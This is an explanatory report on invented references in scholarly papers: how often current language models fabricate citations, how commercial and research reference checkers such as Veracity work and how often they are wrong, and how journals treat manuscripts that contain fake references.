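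An invented reference reaches print only if nobody looks it up. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers about their habits and received 94 usable responses. They found that 41.5% of respondents copied and pasted entries in BibTeX, a common file format for references, without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 (17%) said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 41% said they came across hallucinated references often or very often.

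Reviewers are a weak safeguard against fake references. Of the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Most respondents (91.5%) held authors primarily responsible for the accuracy of references, and only 3% held reviewers responsible.

The survey is small, and Xu and colleagues recruited people through social media and by emailing authors and committee members of eight computing conferences. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. Xu and colleagues also suspect that respondents exaggerated how careful they were, because 87% claimed to verify references, which is hard to reconcile with the number who admitted pasting them in unchecked. Respondents' actual habits are therefore probably somewhat worse than they reported.

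### Tests of the newest models

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 seem to disagree about whether current models still invent references.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, re-tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding, from a 2023 experiment by Walters and Wilder, was that 55% of the references in short literature reviews written by ChatGPT were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a reference, "though some models still do".

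Queen and Zou class the old finding as "expired", along with 21 of the other 49. A finding expires when the trend across models falls to a fifth of the original effect, so a rate of 55% would only have to fall to 11%. The results for individual models are more informative. Turner (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets them as showing that the best current models have rates at or near zero.

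Topaz and colleagues got much worse results in September. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models without web search to supply it, including an identifier. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no publication. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their references were correct in every field.

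The best models did better than these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier 78% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 76% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of fabrication, at 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer in 52% of cases, stating that it could not supply reliable details. When it did answer, it fabricated 21% of its references. Declining is better than guessing, but only one other model declined with any regularity.

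Both studies can be right, because they set different tasks. A model writing a literature review can choose what to cite, and it is likely to choose well-known papers, whose references it can reproduce accurately. It loses that choice when it has to fill a particular gap. The gaps were also unusually hard to fill, because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was itself a fabrication that Topaz and colleagues had found in print, so there may have been no real paper that fitted well. The lack of a suitable paper can't be the whole explanation, though, since the best models found a real paper for most passages.

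The biomedical test also used different models, which went up to May 2026, while Queen and Zou included newer ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A few months could matter because models are improving quickly. Still, Queen and Zou found that hallucination on niche subjects had weakened but not disappeared, which suggests that narrow requests remain harder even for recent models.

Asking a model for a reference to support a finished sentence is much closer to the biomedical test than to a literature review. The model will often have a search tool, which should help. It is fair to conclude that the newest models seldom invent references when they can choose what to cite, but that asking for one specific source without a search is still risky.

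### Will better models clean up the literature?

The number of invented references in print depends on more than the quality of the models. Roughly,

$$N = R \times f \times s$$

where $R$ is the number of references that authors take from models, $f$ is the share of them that the models invented, and $s$ is the share of those inventions that survive every check before publication.

Recent evidence shows that $N$ can rise while $f$ falls. ChatGPT fabricated 55% of its references in the 2023 experiment, and GPT-4o fabricated 20% in 2025. Over the same period, the Lancet audit found that fabricated references per 10,000 biomedical papers rose from about 4 to about 51. If those two rates were typical of the models authors were using, $R \times s$ must have grown more than thirtyfold. The calculation is crude because the two experiments covered different topics, but it shows that heavier use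 can easily outweigh improvements in the models. If $f$ is close to zero in the newest models, it has fallen much further than it did between 2023 and 2025, and heavier use would be less likely to cancel out the improvement.

Authors will not all switch to the newest models at once. Older and smaller models remain available, often free or at low cost, and they are much worse at providing real references. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, when a developer had models of several sizes, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13% verifiable references, compared with 35% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a very small model from Mistral fabricated 98% of its references. Cheaper models are not always worse, though. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, fabricated fewer references than most of the commercial models. None of these tests measured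 how many authors still write with the weaker models.

Invented references could also spread through copying alone. Google Scholar counts 220 citations to the wrong AugMix title that Xu and colleagues traced to a faulty "cite" button. They also found that later papers had copied a false entry from a prominent paper. Tay's example with 43 citations may have spread the same way, and he warns against assuming that it came from a language model.

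Copying looks like a minor source of invalid references so far. The ten most repeated entries that Xu and colleagues list account for only 48 of their 739 invalid references. Models also don't seem to be repeating fabrications that have already been published. Topaz and colleagues removed published fabrications from passages and gave those passages to models. The models almost always invented something else, and the identifier matched the published one in 0.1% of cases. This could change, because many of the published fabrications are recent and may not yet be in the training data.

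Publication delay is the best documented of the three causes. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), an analysis of 1,845 publications that compare language models, found that the models' median age was 474 days when the results appeared online. In 2024, the median was 504 days for journal articles but 226 for preprints. Turner gives the example of a PLOS One article from April 2026 that still tested GPT-4o.

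These ages exaggerate the delay for invented references. They are the ages of the models that researchers studied, and an author may test one model early in a project and use a newer one to write up the results. The time from submission to print is a better guide, and Topaz's group puts it at 100 to 200 days for a typical biomedical paper. A manuscript written with help from the newest model in Queen and Zou's study and submitted at the end of September 2026 would therefore appear between January and April 2027. If better models are reducing the number of invented references, the drop should show up first on arXiv, where papers appear within days.

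## What does Grounded AI's checking tool do, and who uses it?

Publishers can look for invented references before they accept a paper, and Grounded AI sells its Veracity tool for this purpose. The company's co-founders are Joe Shockman, the chief executive; Nick Morley, who heads product development; and Konrad Rzezniczak, the chief technology officer. Naddaf and Quill say the company is based in Stevenage, although Shockman works from Oregon and the company issued a September 2026 announcement from Cambridge. Its partnership announcements do not give its founding date, funding or number of employees.

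*Meet the startups*, a profile by Northern Data Group, which provided Grounded AI with computing power, describes an early version of Veracity that sat between a language model and its user and checked the model's facts. The founders planned to start with science and law and later offer it more widely. The version that publishers use instead checks the references in a manuscript, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Grounded AI's tool is unrelated to the open-source program in *Veracity* (2025), which assesses claims that members of the public submit.

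### What Veracity checks

Veracity first matches each reference to a record of a real work. Hansen (2026), in *Grounded AI Partners with Silverchair to Bring Veracity’s Citation Analysis*, lists its other checks for editors who use ScholarOne Manuscripts, which journals use to receive and handle submissions. Veracity compares the reference's DOI, date, authors and journal with the matched record, looks for the work in databases of retracted papers, and assesses whether the source supports the sentence that cites it. These checks depend on the first match, so if Veracity picks the wrong record, it will compare the reference with the wrong details and could miss a retraction. Neither Hansen nor Naddaf and Quill name the databases it searches, so outsiders can't tell how well it covers books or small journals.

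Some of the promises go too far, such as Hansen's claim that the metadata check will "eliminate metadata corruption". The check can only point out errors for somebody else to fix.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is much harder than finding the source, and Grounded AI's partners describe this check differently. Hum's *Alchemist Review FAQ*, a help page for a program that used Grounded AI's checks, describes a test of whether the source and the manuscript share a topic. SciFlow (2026), a company that makes writing software for researchers, promises "signals" that a citation may not clearly support a claim. Hansen describes the most demanding check, an evaluation of whether sources "accurately support" the claims around them.

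The corrected reference in the dental paper cites Cabanac's preprint for a sentence about what ChatGPT overlooks. The preprint is older than ChatGPT, so a test of support should reject it, but a test of topic might accept it because the preprint and the sentence both concern machine-written text.

To judge whether a cited work supports a claim, the software also needs to read that work, and many articles are behind paywalls. Hansen mentions that Veracity highlights sources that are hard to verify and "paywalled reference anomalies", but does not explain what the tool reads when it can't open an article. An abstract is often enough to identify the topic but not to confirm a particular number.

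If this check worked well, it would flag a lot of errors. Baethge and Jergas found that about 17% of quotations in medical papers misrepresent their source, so a manuscript with 40 quotations would contain about seven errors. Editors would see these errors far more often than invented references.

### Has anyone tested it?

No independent test of Veracity's accuracy appears to have been published. The table shows any evidence from outside the company for each of Veracity's main checks.

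| Check | Evidence that outsiders can examine |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Nature's manual check of 100 publications |
| Are the details correct? | Morley's published examples |
| Has the source been retracted? | None known |
| Does it support the claim? | None known |

Nature's check is the closest thing to a test of Veracity's accuracy. Nature confirmed invalid references in 65 of the 100 top-ranked publications, and 13 were unclear, so the ranking was right for about 65% to 78% of them. This range is favourable to the tool because these were its strongest cases and a publication counted as a success even if only one of its flagged references was invalid. The check also doesn't measure how many invalid references Veracity missed.

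Anyone can look up Morley's examples and confirm that the tool can find real errors. But he chose them from its successes, so we can't calculate an error rate from them. A proper test would run Veracity on manuscripts in which people had already checked every reference, then count the false flags and the errors it missed. Grounded AI's team told Nature that some of the tool's flags are wrong and that they are still improving it.

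Morley nevertheless describes the problem as "entirely solvable with the right verification procedures in place". The 13 unclear publications count against this, since journalists with time to search by hand could not resolve them. Software could still plausibly catch most invented references that name a well-indexed journal.

### What an editor sees

Hum, a software company, provides the most detailed public account of how such checks work. Its program Alchemist Review summarizes a manuscript, evaluates its references and lets editors question a chatbot about it. The program collects new manuscripts from the journal's submission system every hour and usually has results within a day.

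The editor first sees a list of manuscripts, with a count of red, yellow and grey references for each. Red means a missing DOI, an invalid reference or a known retraction. Yellow means a possible problem, such as doubtful relevance, and grey marks things like self-citations or references the text never cites. According to the glossary in Hum's *Alchemist Review*, the editor can then open a table that links each entry to the full reference and to the places where the manuscript cites it.

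The red category includes both strong and weak evidence that a reference is invalid. Many books and older articles never had a DOI, so a history manuscript could have 20 red references that are all genuine. An editor who looked only at the count could easily suspect an honest author.

Hum treats hallucinated references as "a strong indicator of AI misuse", which is reasonable once a person has confirmed that a reference is invented. Its help page currently warns, sensibly, that a reference the software can't verify "is not automatically fabricated". Hum doesn't try to detect AI-written text, because it considers the available detectors unreliable.

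It is unclear whether Grounded AI still supplies these checks. An earlier version of the page credited Grounded AI with six checks, though it listed only five, and mentioned that one of the company's employees joined Hum's interviews with users. The current version does not name Grounded AI and lists only three checks, for source and metadata validity, retractions and DOIs. It no longer lists relevance. Hum may have replaced Veracity or stopped naming its supplier.

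### Who uses it

Most of the known users check manuscripts at submission, before peer review. In May 2025, the publishers' association ALPSP carried an announcement that the submission system eWorkflow would use Veracity to screen every manuscript it received (ALPSP, 2025).

IOP Publishing, a physics publisher in Bristol, is the best-documented user. Its head of peer review and research integrity, Kim Eggleton, told Nature that it was screening submissions to all its proprietary journals with Grounded AI's tool. In July, Eggleton (2026) wrote in *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here’s how we’re tackling it* that IOP uses the tool through Alchemist Review and that people still verify the results. If Hum has dropped Veracity, IOP's editors may have stopped using it too.

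IOP's choice is also weaker evidence of quality than an outside customer's choice would be. Research Information reports that IOP helped to develop Alchemist Review with Hum and Grounded AI.

Other publishers have tried the checks on a smaller scale. *Spotlight on* (Simis, 2025), a profile by Hum's marketing director, names AIP Publishing, the American Physical Society and Oxford University Press as early adopters alongside IOP. Hum said Oxford's trial covered a limited set of journals. The engineering society IEEE began a pilot in September 2025, according to Digital Scholarship's *IEEE Launches Pilot with Hum’s Alchemist Review* (2025).

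The agreement with Silverchair, announced on 29 September 2026, could matter more than any of these. Silverchair owns ScholarOne, one of the most widely used submission systems, and the agreement puts Veracity's results next to the other integrity checks that ScholarOne's editors already see, without requiring Hum's program. Many more journals could therefore adopt the tool, but Hansen does not name any that have.

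The Beilstein-Institut, a German foundation that publishes open-access chemistry journals, is adding Veracity to its editorial work. Knowledgespeak's *Beilstein partners with GroundedAI to strengthen citation verification* reports that the tool will look for wrong metadata, irrelevant or untraceable sources and excessive self-citation. Wendy Patterson, the institute's scientific director, calls it a semi-automated layer of quality control that is meant to give editors more time to judge the science.

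SciFlow plans to offer the check even earlier, while researchers are writing. In March 2026 it announced an integration planned for later that year, with two large German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Helmholtz Association, as pilot customers. Authors are best placed to correct honest mistakes because they should know which papers they meant to cite. But a dishonest author could use the check to remove only the fabricated references it detects, leaving the journal with those that are harder to detect.

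Knowledgespeak also reports that eleven publishers and software vendors use Veracity. The figure is believable, since public announcements name six publishers and four software companies, though some of those agreements may be more recent than the count. The count includes pilots, and five of the six named publishers came to Veracity through Hum, so it is a poor guide to how many manuscripts the tool checks.

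### Ten times as many flags in submissions

Shockman says, based on pilot programmes for publishers, that Veracity flags about ten times as many citations in submissions as in published work. Naddaf and Quill infer that publishers catch a large proportion of problem citations, but they don't give the underlying numbers or say which publishers ran the pilots.

Some editors do catch fake references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the Review of International Political Economy, told Nature that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. But a tenfold difference could have several other causes.

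False flags could make the true difference larger or smaller. The average number of flags per manuscript is

$$F = dh + b$$

where $h$ is the number of invalid references, $d$ is the share of them that the tool detects, and $b$ is the number of false flags. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that published papers average 0.1 flags, half of them false, and submissions average one flag. If submissions have the same number of false flags as published papers, they have 19 times as many detected invalid references. If 0.8 of the one flag is false, they have only four times as many. False flags probably are more common in submissions, because copy editors add missing DOIs and standardise the format of references before publication.

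Rejections for reasons unrelated to references could account for the whole difference. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which 100 have five invalid references each and the rest have none. Its editors don't check references, but they accept only three of those 100 because the manuscripts are weak in other ways. They accept 315 of the other 900. The submissions then average 0.5 invalid references and the accepted papers about 0.047, a tenfold difference.

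arXiv provides some evidence that this kind of selection is strong. Its moderators do not systematically check references, yet in Zhao and colleagues' data the rate of hallucinated references was between five and six times as high in rejected manuscripts as in accepted papers. If publishers' checks do explain most of the tenfold difference, they must work mainly by getting whole manuscripts rejected, since the bioRxiv results suggest that journals remove few invented references from the papers they accept.

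Timing probably explains a little of the gap between submissions and published papers. A newly published paper is months older than a manuscript submitted the same day. If the sixfold rise that Topaz and colleagues found between 2023 and 2025 was steady, a delay of 100 to 200 days would make submissions look roughly 30% to 60% worse than published papers, even if journals screened nothing out.

The pilots may also have been unusual, because publishers with a known problem have more reason to try a reference checker. A bad manuscript that several journals reject can appear several times among submissions but only once in print. A few very bad submissions could also account for much of the total, so ten times as many flagged citations may not mean ten times as many affected manuscripts.

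Journals probably keep many invented references out of print, but the tenfold figure can't show how many they catch by checking references. Grounded AI's customers could find out by following a set of manuscripts from submission to publication, checking the tool's flags by hand and recording the reason for each rejection.

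## How reliable are automated reference checkers?

No one has published an independent test of Veracity's accuracy, but several research groups have built similar tools, explained how they work and measured their errors. Most of these tools catch the majority of invented references. They also flag many genuine ones, and because genuine references are far more common, most flags are false alarms.

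### The common procedure

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCiteChecker*, divide reference checking into extraction, recognition and matching. With the matching step broken down further, most checkers follow some version of this procedure:

1. Extract the reference list from the manuscript and separate the entries.
2. Split each entry into fields, such as title, authors, journal, year and DOI.
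3. Look up the DOI, if there is one, and search several databases for the title.
4. Score how closely the records found resemble the entry.
5. Accept the entry if the best score is high enough. Otherwise, search the web or ask a person to check it.

Extraction errors are common because a PDF records the position of each character on the page but not where one reference ends and the next begins, so the software has to work out the boundaries. It can lose the spaces between words, split a reference at a page break, or mistake part of a table for a reference.

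Unusual formatting mostly causes errors in the second step. Journals order and punctuate the fields differently, so HalluCiteChecker uses a trained model that labels each word as part of the title, the author list or one of 16 other fields. If the model labels the journal's name as the title, the tool will search for a paper that doesn't exist.

Missing DOIs and unindexed journals cause errors in the third step. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a test set of 2,526 references, some genuine and some with one of 14 kinds of error. Only 46% of the genuine references had a DOI, and a tool that only looked up DOIs caught 22% of the faulty ones. Checkers therefore depend heavily on title searches, which work only if a database covers the journal. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free tool that searches Crossref, then Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, because Crossref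 can miss preprints, regional journals and older works. HalluCiteChecker's standard setup uses only three databases, which mainly cover computing, physics and mathematics, so it would flag nearly every reference in a history paper.

Searching more databases can make a checker better or worse. If each of three databases independently lacks 10% of genuine works, a tool that flags a reference when any one of them lacks it will wrongly flag 27% of genuine references, while a tool that flags it only when all three lack it will wrongly flag 0.1%. Real databases tend to miss the same obscure works, so the actual gain from requiring all three is smaller. When Kim and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-5.1 look references up, it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing, and it wrongly flagged 48% of the genuine ones.

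In the fourth step, many tools compare titles by counting edits:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

Here $\text{lev}(a,b)$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn title $a$ into title $b$, and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are their lengths. HalluCiteChecker accepts a match at 0.9 or above. The dental paper's reference to Cabanac's preprint would fail this test even with the right journal name, because it omits the second half of the title. Without spaces and punctuation, each half has 52 characters, so the similarity is 0.5. But an 80-character title can pass with eight wrong characters, enough to replace a key word. To prevent this, İlter also required every long word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record.

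Author lists are harder to score because authors often shorten them. When the titles match well but the authors don't, CheckIfExist calculates its confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100, as

$$\text{confidence} = S_{\text{title}} - 0.5 \times (100 - S_{\text{author}})$$

where $S_{\text{author}}$ is the percentage of the real paper's authors whose surnames appear in the reference. Consider a correct reference to a paper with ten authors that names three of them and then says "et al.". Its author score is 30, so its confidence is 65. A reference that gives the same title with ten invented authors gets 50. By this formula, only 15 points separate a normal abbreviation from an invention, before the tool subtracts further penalties for mismatches.

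The fourth step also goes wrong when a database's metadata differ from the publisher's. İlter found a reference that credited a 2023 Nature feature to "Jo, A." instead of its two writers. The name resembles that of the feature's illustrator, Pawel Jońca, so the mistake probably came from automatically collected metadata. A preprint's title can also change between versions. arXiv's lookup service returns only the latest title, so a correct reference to an earlier version may look wrong.

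The last step should distinguish works that a tool could not find from works that it could not check. Databases limit automated searches and sometimes refuse them. Kim and colleagues had to exclude two checkers from their main comparison because these limits kept the tools from returning their own verdicts. If a tool treats a refused search as a failed match, it will flag a genuine reference that it never checked.

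### Why most flags are false

Suppose that 0.2% of references are fabricated, which is close to the rates that Zhao and colleagues estimated for biomedical papers. A checker catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of genuine references. Out of 100,000 references, 200 are fabricated and the checker flags 190 of them. It also flags 998 of the 99,800 genuine ones. The share of its flags that are right is

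$$\frac{0.002 \times 0.95}{0.002 \times 0.95 + 0.998 \times 0.01} \approx 0.16$$

So about five out of six flags are on genuine references, even though the checker classifies 99% of references correctly. Catching every fabricated reference would add only ten correct flags, but cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 900 false flags, and two-thirds of the remaining flags would be correct.

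The chance of a false flag also grows with the number of references in a manuscript. If a paper has 50 genuine references and the checker has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false flag is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%. An editor who rejected every flagged manuscript would turn away more than a third of papers like this one.

In two audits, an even smaller share of suspicious references turned out to be invented, about 6% in Denny and colleagues' audit and 4% in İlter's.

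Kim and colleagues did the same calculation for real checkers, assuming that 2% of references are faulty. The best independent tool in their comparison was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro working from memory, and about 16% of its flags would be correct. It caught less than half of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones, so the match with the figure in the example above is a coincidence. The assumed rate of 2% is close to what Zhao and colleagues found on SSRN, but several times their estimates for the other collections. If only 0.2% of references were faulty, about one in 53 of the model's flags would be correct.

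### From 17% to 0.14%

The figure of 17% for AI survey papers, which İlter later withdrew, shows what can happen when nobody checks the flags. The first version of the preprint counted 939 of 5,514 citations as "phantoms". İlter called this a lower bound, because some citations that the software could not classify might also have been phantoms. After a reader asked how the 17% fitted with the preprint's breakdown of the failures, İlter rechecked the data.

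The software searched the PDF text for DOIs using a pattern that allowed letters, dots, colons and slashes after a valid DOI. When the PDF conversion dropped the space after a DOI, the match ran on into the next item. In one case, the software joined a genuine DOI to the web address after it, looked up the combined string and recorded the failed lookup as an invented identifier. Of the 154 phantoms that İlter had classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached and 33 had lost their endings. Of all 939 phantoms, 208 matched no reference in the papers and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines.

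The software had also failed to extract any citations from 16 of the 50 papers. These papers contained a third of all the references and nine of the 13 that İlter later judged to be fabricated, so the first count could not have included most of the fabrications.

For the re-audit, İlter extracted 9,281 references from the source files for all 50 papers, where references are much easier to separate than in PDFs. The new software verified 93% of them and never treated an unanswered search as evidence that a work didn't exist. İlter then reviewed the 326 doubtful references. Of the 9,012 references that could be checked, İlter found that 13 (0.14%) were fabricated.

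The new figure also has weaknesses. İlter prepared the verdicts with the help of an AI assistant, no second person checked them, and 280 of the 326 were based on records already found and general knowledge of the literature. But these weaknesses are small compared with the correction. Counting all four unresolved references as fabricated would raise the rate only to 0.19%.

### Screening in practice

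The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, has published one of the fullest accounts of large-scale screening. The screening began with a small test by the AI-detection company GPTZero. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, reports a scan of 300 submissions that confirmed an invented reference in 50 of them. Many of these references were to real papers but listed the wrong authors. For example, one reference to a well-known test of language models gave the first three authors correctly and then added seven people who had not worked on it.

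The company's co-founder, Alex Cui, told Naddaf and Quill that it then screened more than 700,000 citations in ICLR 2026 submissions and flagged 9,000 (1.3%) for people to check. The conference's programme chairs said that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. That is about 5% of the 19,525 valid submissions, much less than the 17% in the first test, so the 300 papers in that test were probably not typical.

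The 9,000 flags across 1,000 manuscripts average nine each, but audits of published papers usually find only one or two invented references in an affected paper. A few manuscripts may have had very many flags. The chairs may also have counted manuscripts after an early round of checking had cleared others.

ICLR (2026) acknowledges that its screening system had "a significant false positive rate". For instance, it flagged references in which authors had translated a non-English title into English. Area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, therefore checked the flags first, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. At least three people looked at every flagged paper. At five minutes per flag, checking 9,000 flags once would take 750 hours.

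The chairs declined to tell Nature how many manuscripts contained hallucinated references. But ICLR rejected 779 submissions without full review for violations of all kinds, so it can't have rejected more than that for hallucinated references. At least a fifth of the flagged manuscripts must have been cleared, withdrawn or dealt with in some other way.

GPTZero says its tool is more than 99% accurate, according to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. In BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*, the critic Attard-Frost points out that a 1% error rate would mean 200 false accusations among ICLR's 20,000 submissions. The problem is larger if the 99% applies to individual references, which are what the tool checks, because 1% of 700,000 references would be 7,000 false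 flags, most of the 9,000. The company's claim is hard to evaluate without knowing what it counted as an error.

The Swiss publisher Frontiers has developed a tool that flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. The tool also flags irrelevant and retracted sources, so this figure is not an estimate of how many manuscripts contain invented references. Elena Vicario, the publisher's head of research integrity, told Nature that some flags turn out to be wrong, which makes it difficult to measure any one kind of problem.

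Some people use simpler methods. Alison Johnston, the political-science editor who rejected a quarter of her January submissions, uses the plagiarism checker iThenticate, which compares a manuscript's references with published bibliographies. A genuine reference will often appear there in full, so she searches by hand for any that match only partly. This should work well for widely cited papers, but a genuine paper that few people have cited could look as suspicious as an invented one. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist, samples references from Crossref. He has reported more than 500 papers on PubPeer for broken or mismatched DOIs, after checking them himself.

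### How the tools compare

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr published a test of five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors, wrong DOIs and works they could not verify.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
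| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

The best tools caught almost all the faulty references but also flagged about half of the genuine ones. HalRef flagged genuine references slightly more often than faulty ones, so its flags did not help identify faulty references in this test. It is designed for papers in the ACL language-processing conference format, which may explain the poor result. HalluCiteChecker gave the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the faulty references.

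Hallucinator had the best balance, but if only 0.2% of references were faulty, only about one in 225 of its flags would be correct. The exact number means little, because the test was small and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document. Still, the false-positive rates are so high that a larger test probably wouldn't change the conclusion that a person has to check every flag.

The HalluCiteChecker paper mainly evaluates the tool's speed, which was at most 35 seconds per paper on an ordinary laptop. It also confirms that the tool finds the invented references from the same team's earlier audit of ACL conferences. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the audit used similar matching rules and the same databases, and the test would not include any invented reference that both methods miss. The tool runs offline, so reviewers can use it without sending a confidential manuscript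 to an outside service. ACL ran its own automated check on the final versions of accepted papers, when anonymity no longer mattered.

The best published scores come from tests on tidier references. Khajavi and colleagues tested their tool, CiteCheck, on 792 physics references, some of which they had deliberately corrupted. CiteCheck finds the real publication closest to each reference and has a language model compare the two. It correctly classified 88.9% of the references as exact, real but with wrong details, or completely fabricated. Fabrications were the easiest to recognise, and most mistakes were between exact references and those with small errors. The strongest general-purpose model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and worked examples, reached 83.2%.

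These scores probably overstate how well CiteCheck would do on real manuscripts. Khajavi and colleagues put every reference into the same format, and 85% of the originals were on arXiv, where they are easy to find. Such conditions can matter a lot. In *CiteAudit*, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references taken from official bibliographic records, but it wrongly flagged 1,379 (48%) of the 2,889 genuine references collected from real papers and other sources. The latter references had more noise and missing details.

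GPTZero did no better on the real-world references in CiteAudit. It caught 338 of 467 fakes (72%) but wrongly flagged 1,358 of the genuine references (47%). CiteAudit's own tool caught 95% and wrongly flagged 5%, by far the best result in the comparison. The comparison may favour that tool, because its developers also wrote the rules for deciding which references were fake. GPTZero's result also seems inconsistent with the ICLR screening. At a false-positive rate of 47%, it would have flagged about 330,000 of the 700,000 citations, but it flagged only 9,000. The company may have used a stricter setting for ICLR, or filtered the results before passing them to people.

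Kim and colleagues found false-positive rates from 4% to 70% in their main comparison. Rewording the instructions alone shifted a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Most of the language models were also more likely to wrongly flag papers published after their training data ended. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% for papers from 2021 to 2023 to 76% for papers from 2024 and 2025. A tool that relies on a model's memory will therefore be least reliable for new papers, unless somebody keeps updating the model.

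Combining methods seems to work better. Kim and colleagues first ran a rule-based checker, bibtex-updater, then asked a language model only about the references the checker couldn't settle. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the combination caught 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. They treat this result as an upper limit on performance because they developed the checker alongside the test. Even at those rates, if 0.2% of references were faulty, only about one in 20 flagged references would be faulty.

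Cabanac has worked with the French research agency CNRS on another tool, bibCheck, which checks whether a cited work exists and whether a journal has retracted it. CNRS scientists can use it for free. Naddaf and Quill report no accuracy figures for it, and none of these comparisons included it.

Which tool performs best also depends on what counts as a hallucination. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on real works with wrong details as false positives, bibtex-updater alone beat the two-stage system. An editor looking only for nonexistent works may therefore need a different tool from a publisher that wants every reference to be correct.

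### Does the source support the claim?

All of these tests cover whether a source exists and whether the reference describes it correctly, but not whether the source supports the sentence that cites it. This is true of CiteAudit too, despite its subtitle, "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?"

To check whether a reference supports the claim it's cited for, software has to identify that claim, obtain the source's full text, find the relevant passage and decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. A sentence may make three claims and end with four references, without showing which reference belongs to which claim. The decision can also depend on a single word. For example, a medical paper reported 42 patients where its source had reported 42 abscesses, so the claim was wrong even though the topic and number matched.

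Quotation errors are much more common than invented references, so a checker's flags are more likely to be right at the same level of accuracy. At the 17% error rate that Baethge and Jergas found for medical quotations, a checker that caught 95% of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% of accurate quotations would be right in 95% of its flags, compared with 16% for invented references. There is little reason to expect so few false positives, though, because judging meaning is harder than comparing titles. If the checker caught 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged 20% of accurate quotations, 45% of its flags would be right. An editor could still learn more from these flags than from those of most of the existence checks described above.

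Khajavi and colleagues note that research on checking claims generally assumes that references lead to real documents, so a tool must first check that the reference exists. A fabricated reference can still pass the second check, of whether the source supports the claim. One of İlter's 13 fabricated references has the correct arXiv number for Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, but gives it invented authors and a longer title. Software that followed the number would open the real paper and might correctly mark the claim as supported. İlter recommends keeping the results of the two checks separate and recording when a tool could not perform a check, which will often happen when the source is behind a paywall.

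## What do journals do when they find an invented reference?

A journal's options depend mainly on whether it has published the paper. Before publication, an editor can ask the author about the reference, send the manuscript back for revision or reject it. After publication, the journal can issue a correction, which fixes the paper and tells readers what changed. It can also retract the paper, which marks all of it as unreliable, though the text usually stays online. While the facts are unclear, it can attach an expression of concern, a notice that an investigation is under way. Some journals also report authors to their universities or refuse to consider their work again.

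### What happens to submissions

All five publishers in the audit told Naddaf and Quill that they check references during screening and editing, but they respond differently when they find invented ones. Springer Nature has the strictest stated rule, which is to withdraw any submission with hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the manuscript, or may let the authors revise it if its conclusions hold without the bad references and nothing points to wider misconduct. Wiley said it may raise "minor issues" with the author, which leaves open what counts as minor. Naddaf and Quill give no specific rule for Elsevier, the largest of the five.

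Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch in May that it sends manuscripts with doubtful references back to their authors, but usually rejects them if such references make up "more than a small proportion" of the list or badly damage the manuscript. One invented reference among 50 would presumably fall below that threshold. Most affected papers in print have only one or two invented references, so if submissions are similar, most authors caught under this rule will get a chance to revise. But an author can then delete the invented reference, leaving later readers with no warning that nobody checked the list.

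Alison Johnston is stricter at the Review of International Political Economy, even though Taylor & Francis publishes it. She found fake references in a quarter of her January 2026 submissions. When she finds one, she rejects the manuscript and doesn't let the authors resubmit it to her journal. They can still send it elsewhere, and her rule doesn't bar them from submitting other manuscripts to her. The same mistake can therefore lead to very different outcomes at two journals owned by one company.

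A rule with no second chance is harsh on anyone who cites a real but obscure source that an editor can't find. Johnston checks suspicious references by hand, which should prevent most such mistakes. But Nature's journalists did the same and could not reach a conclusion about 13 of the 100 publications they checked.

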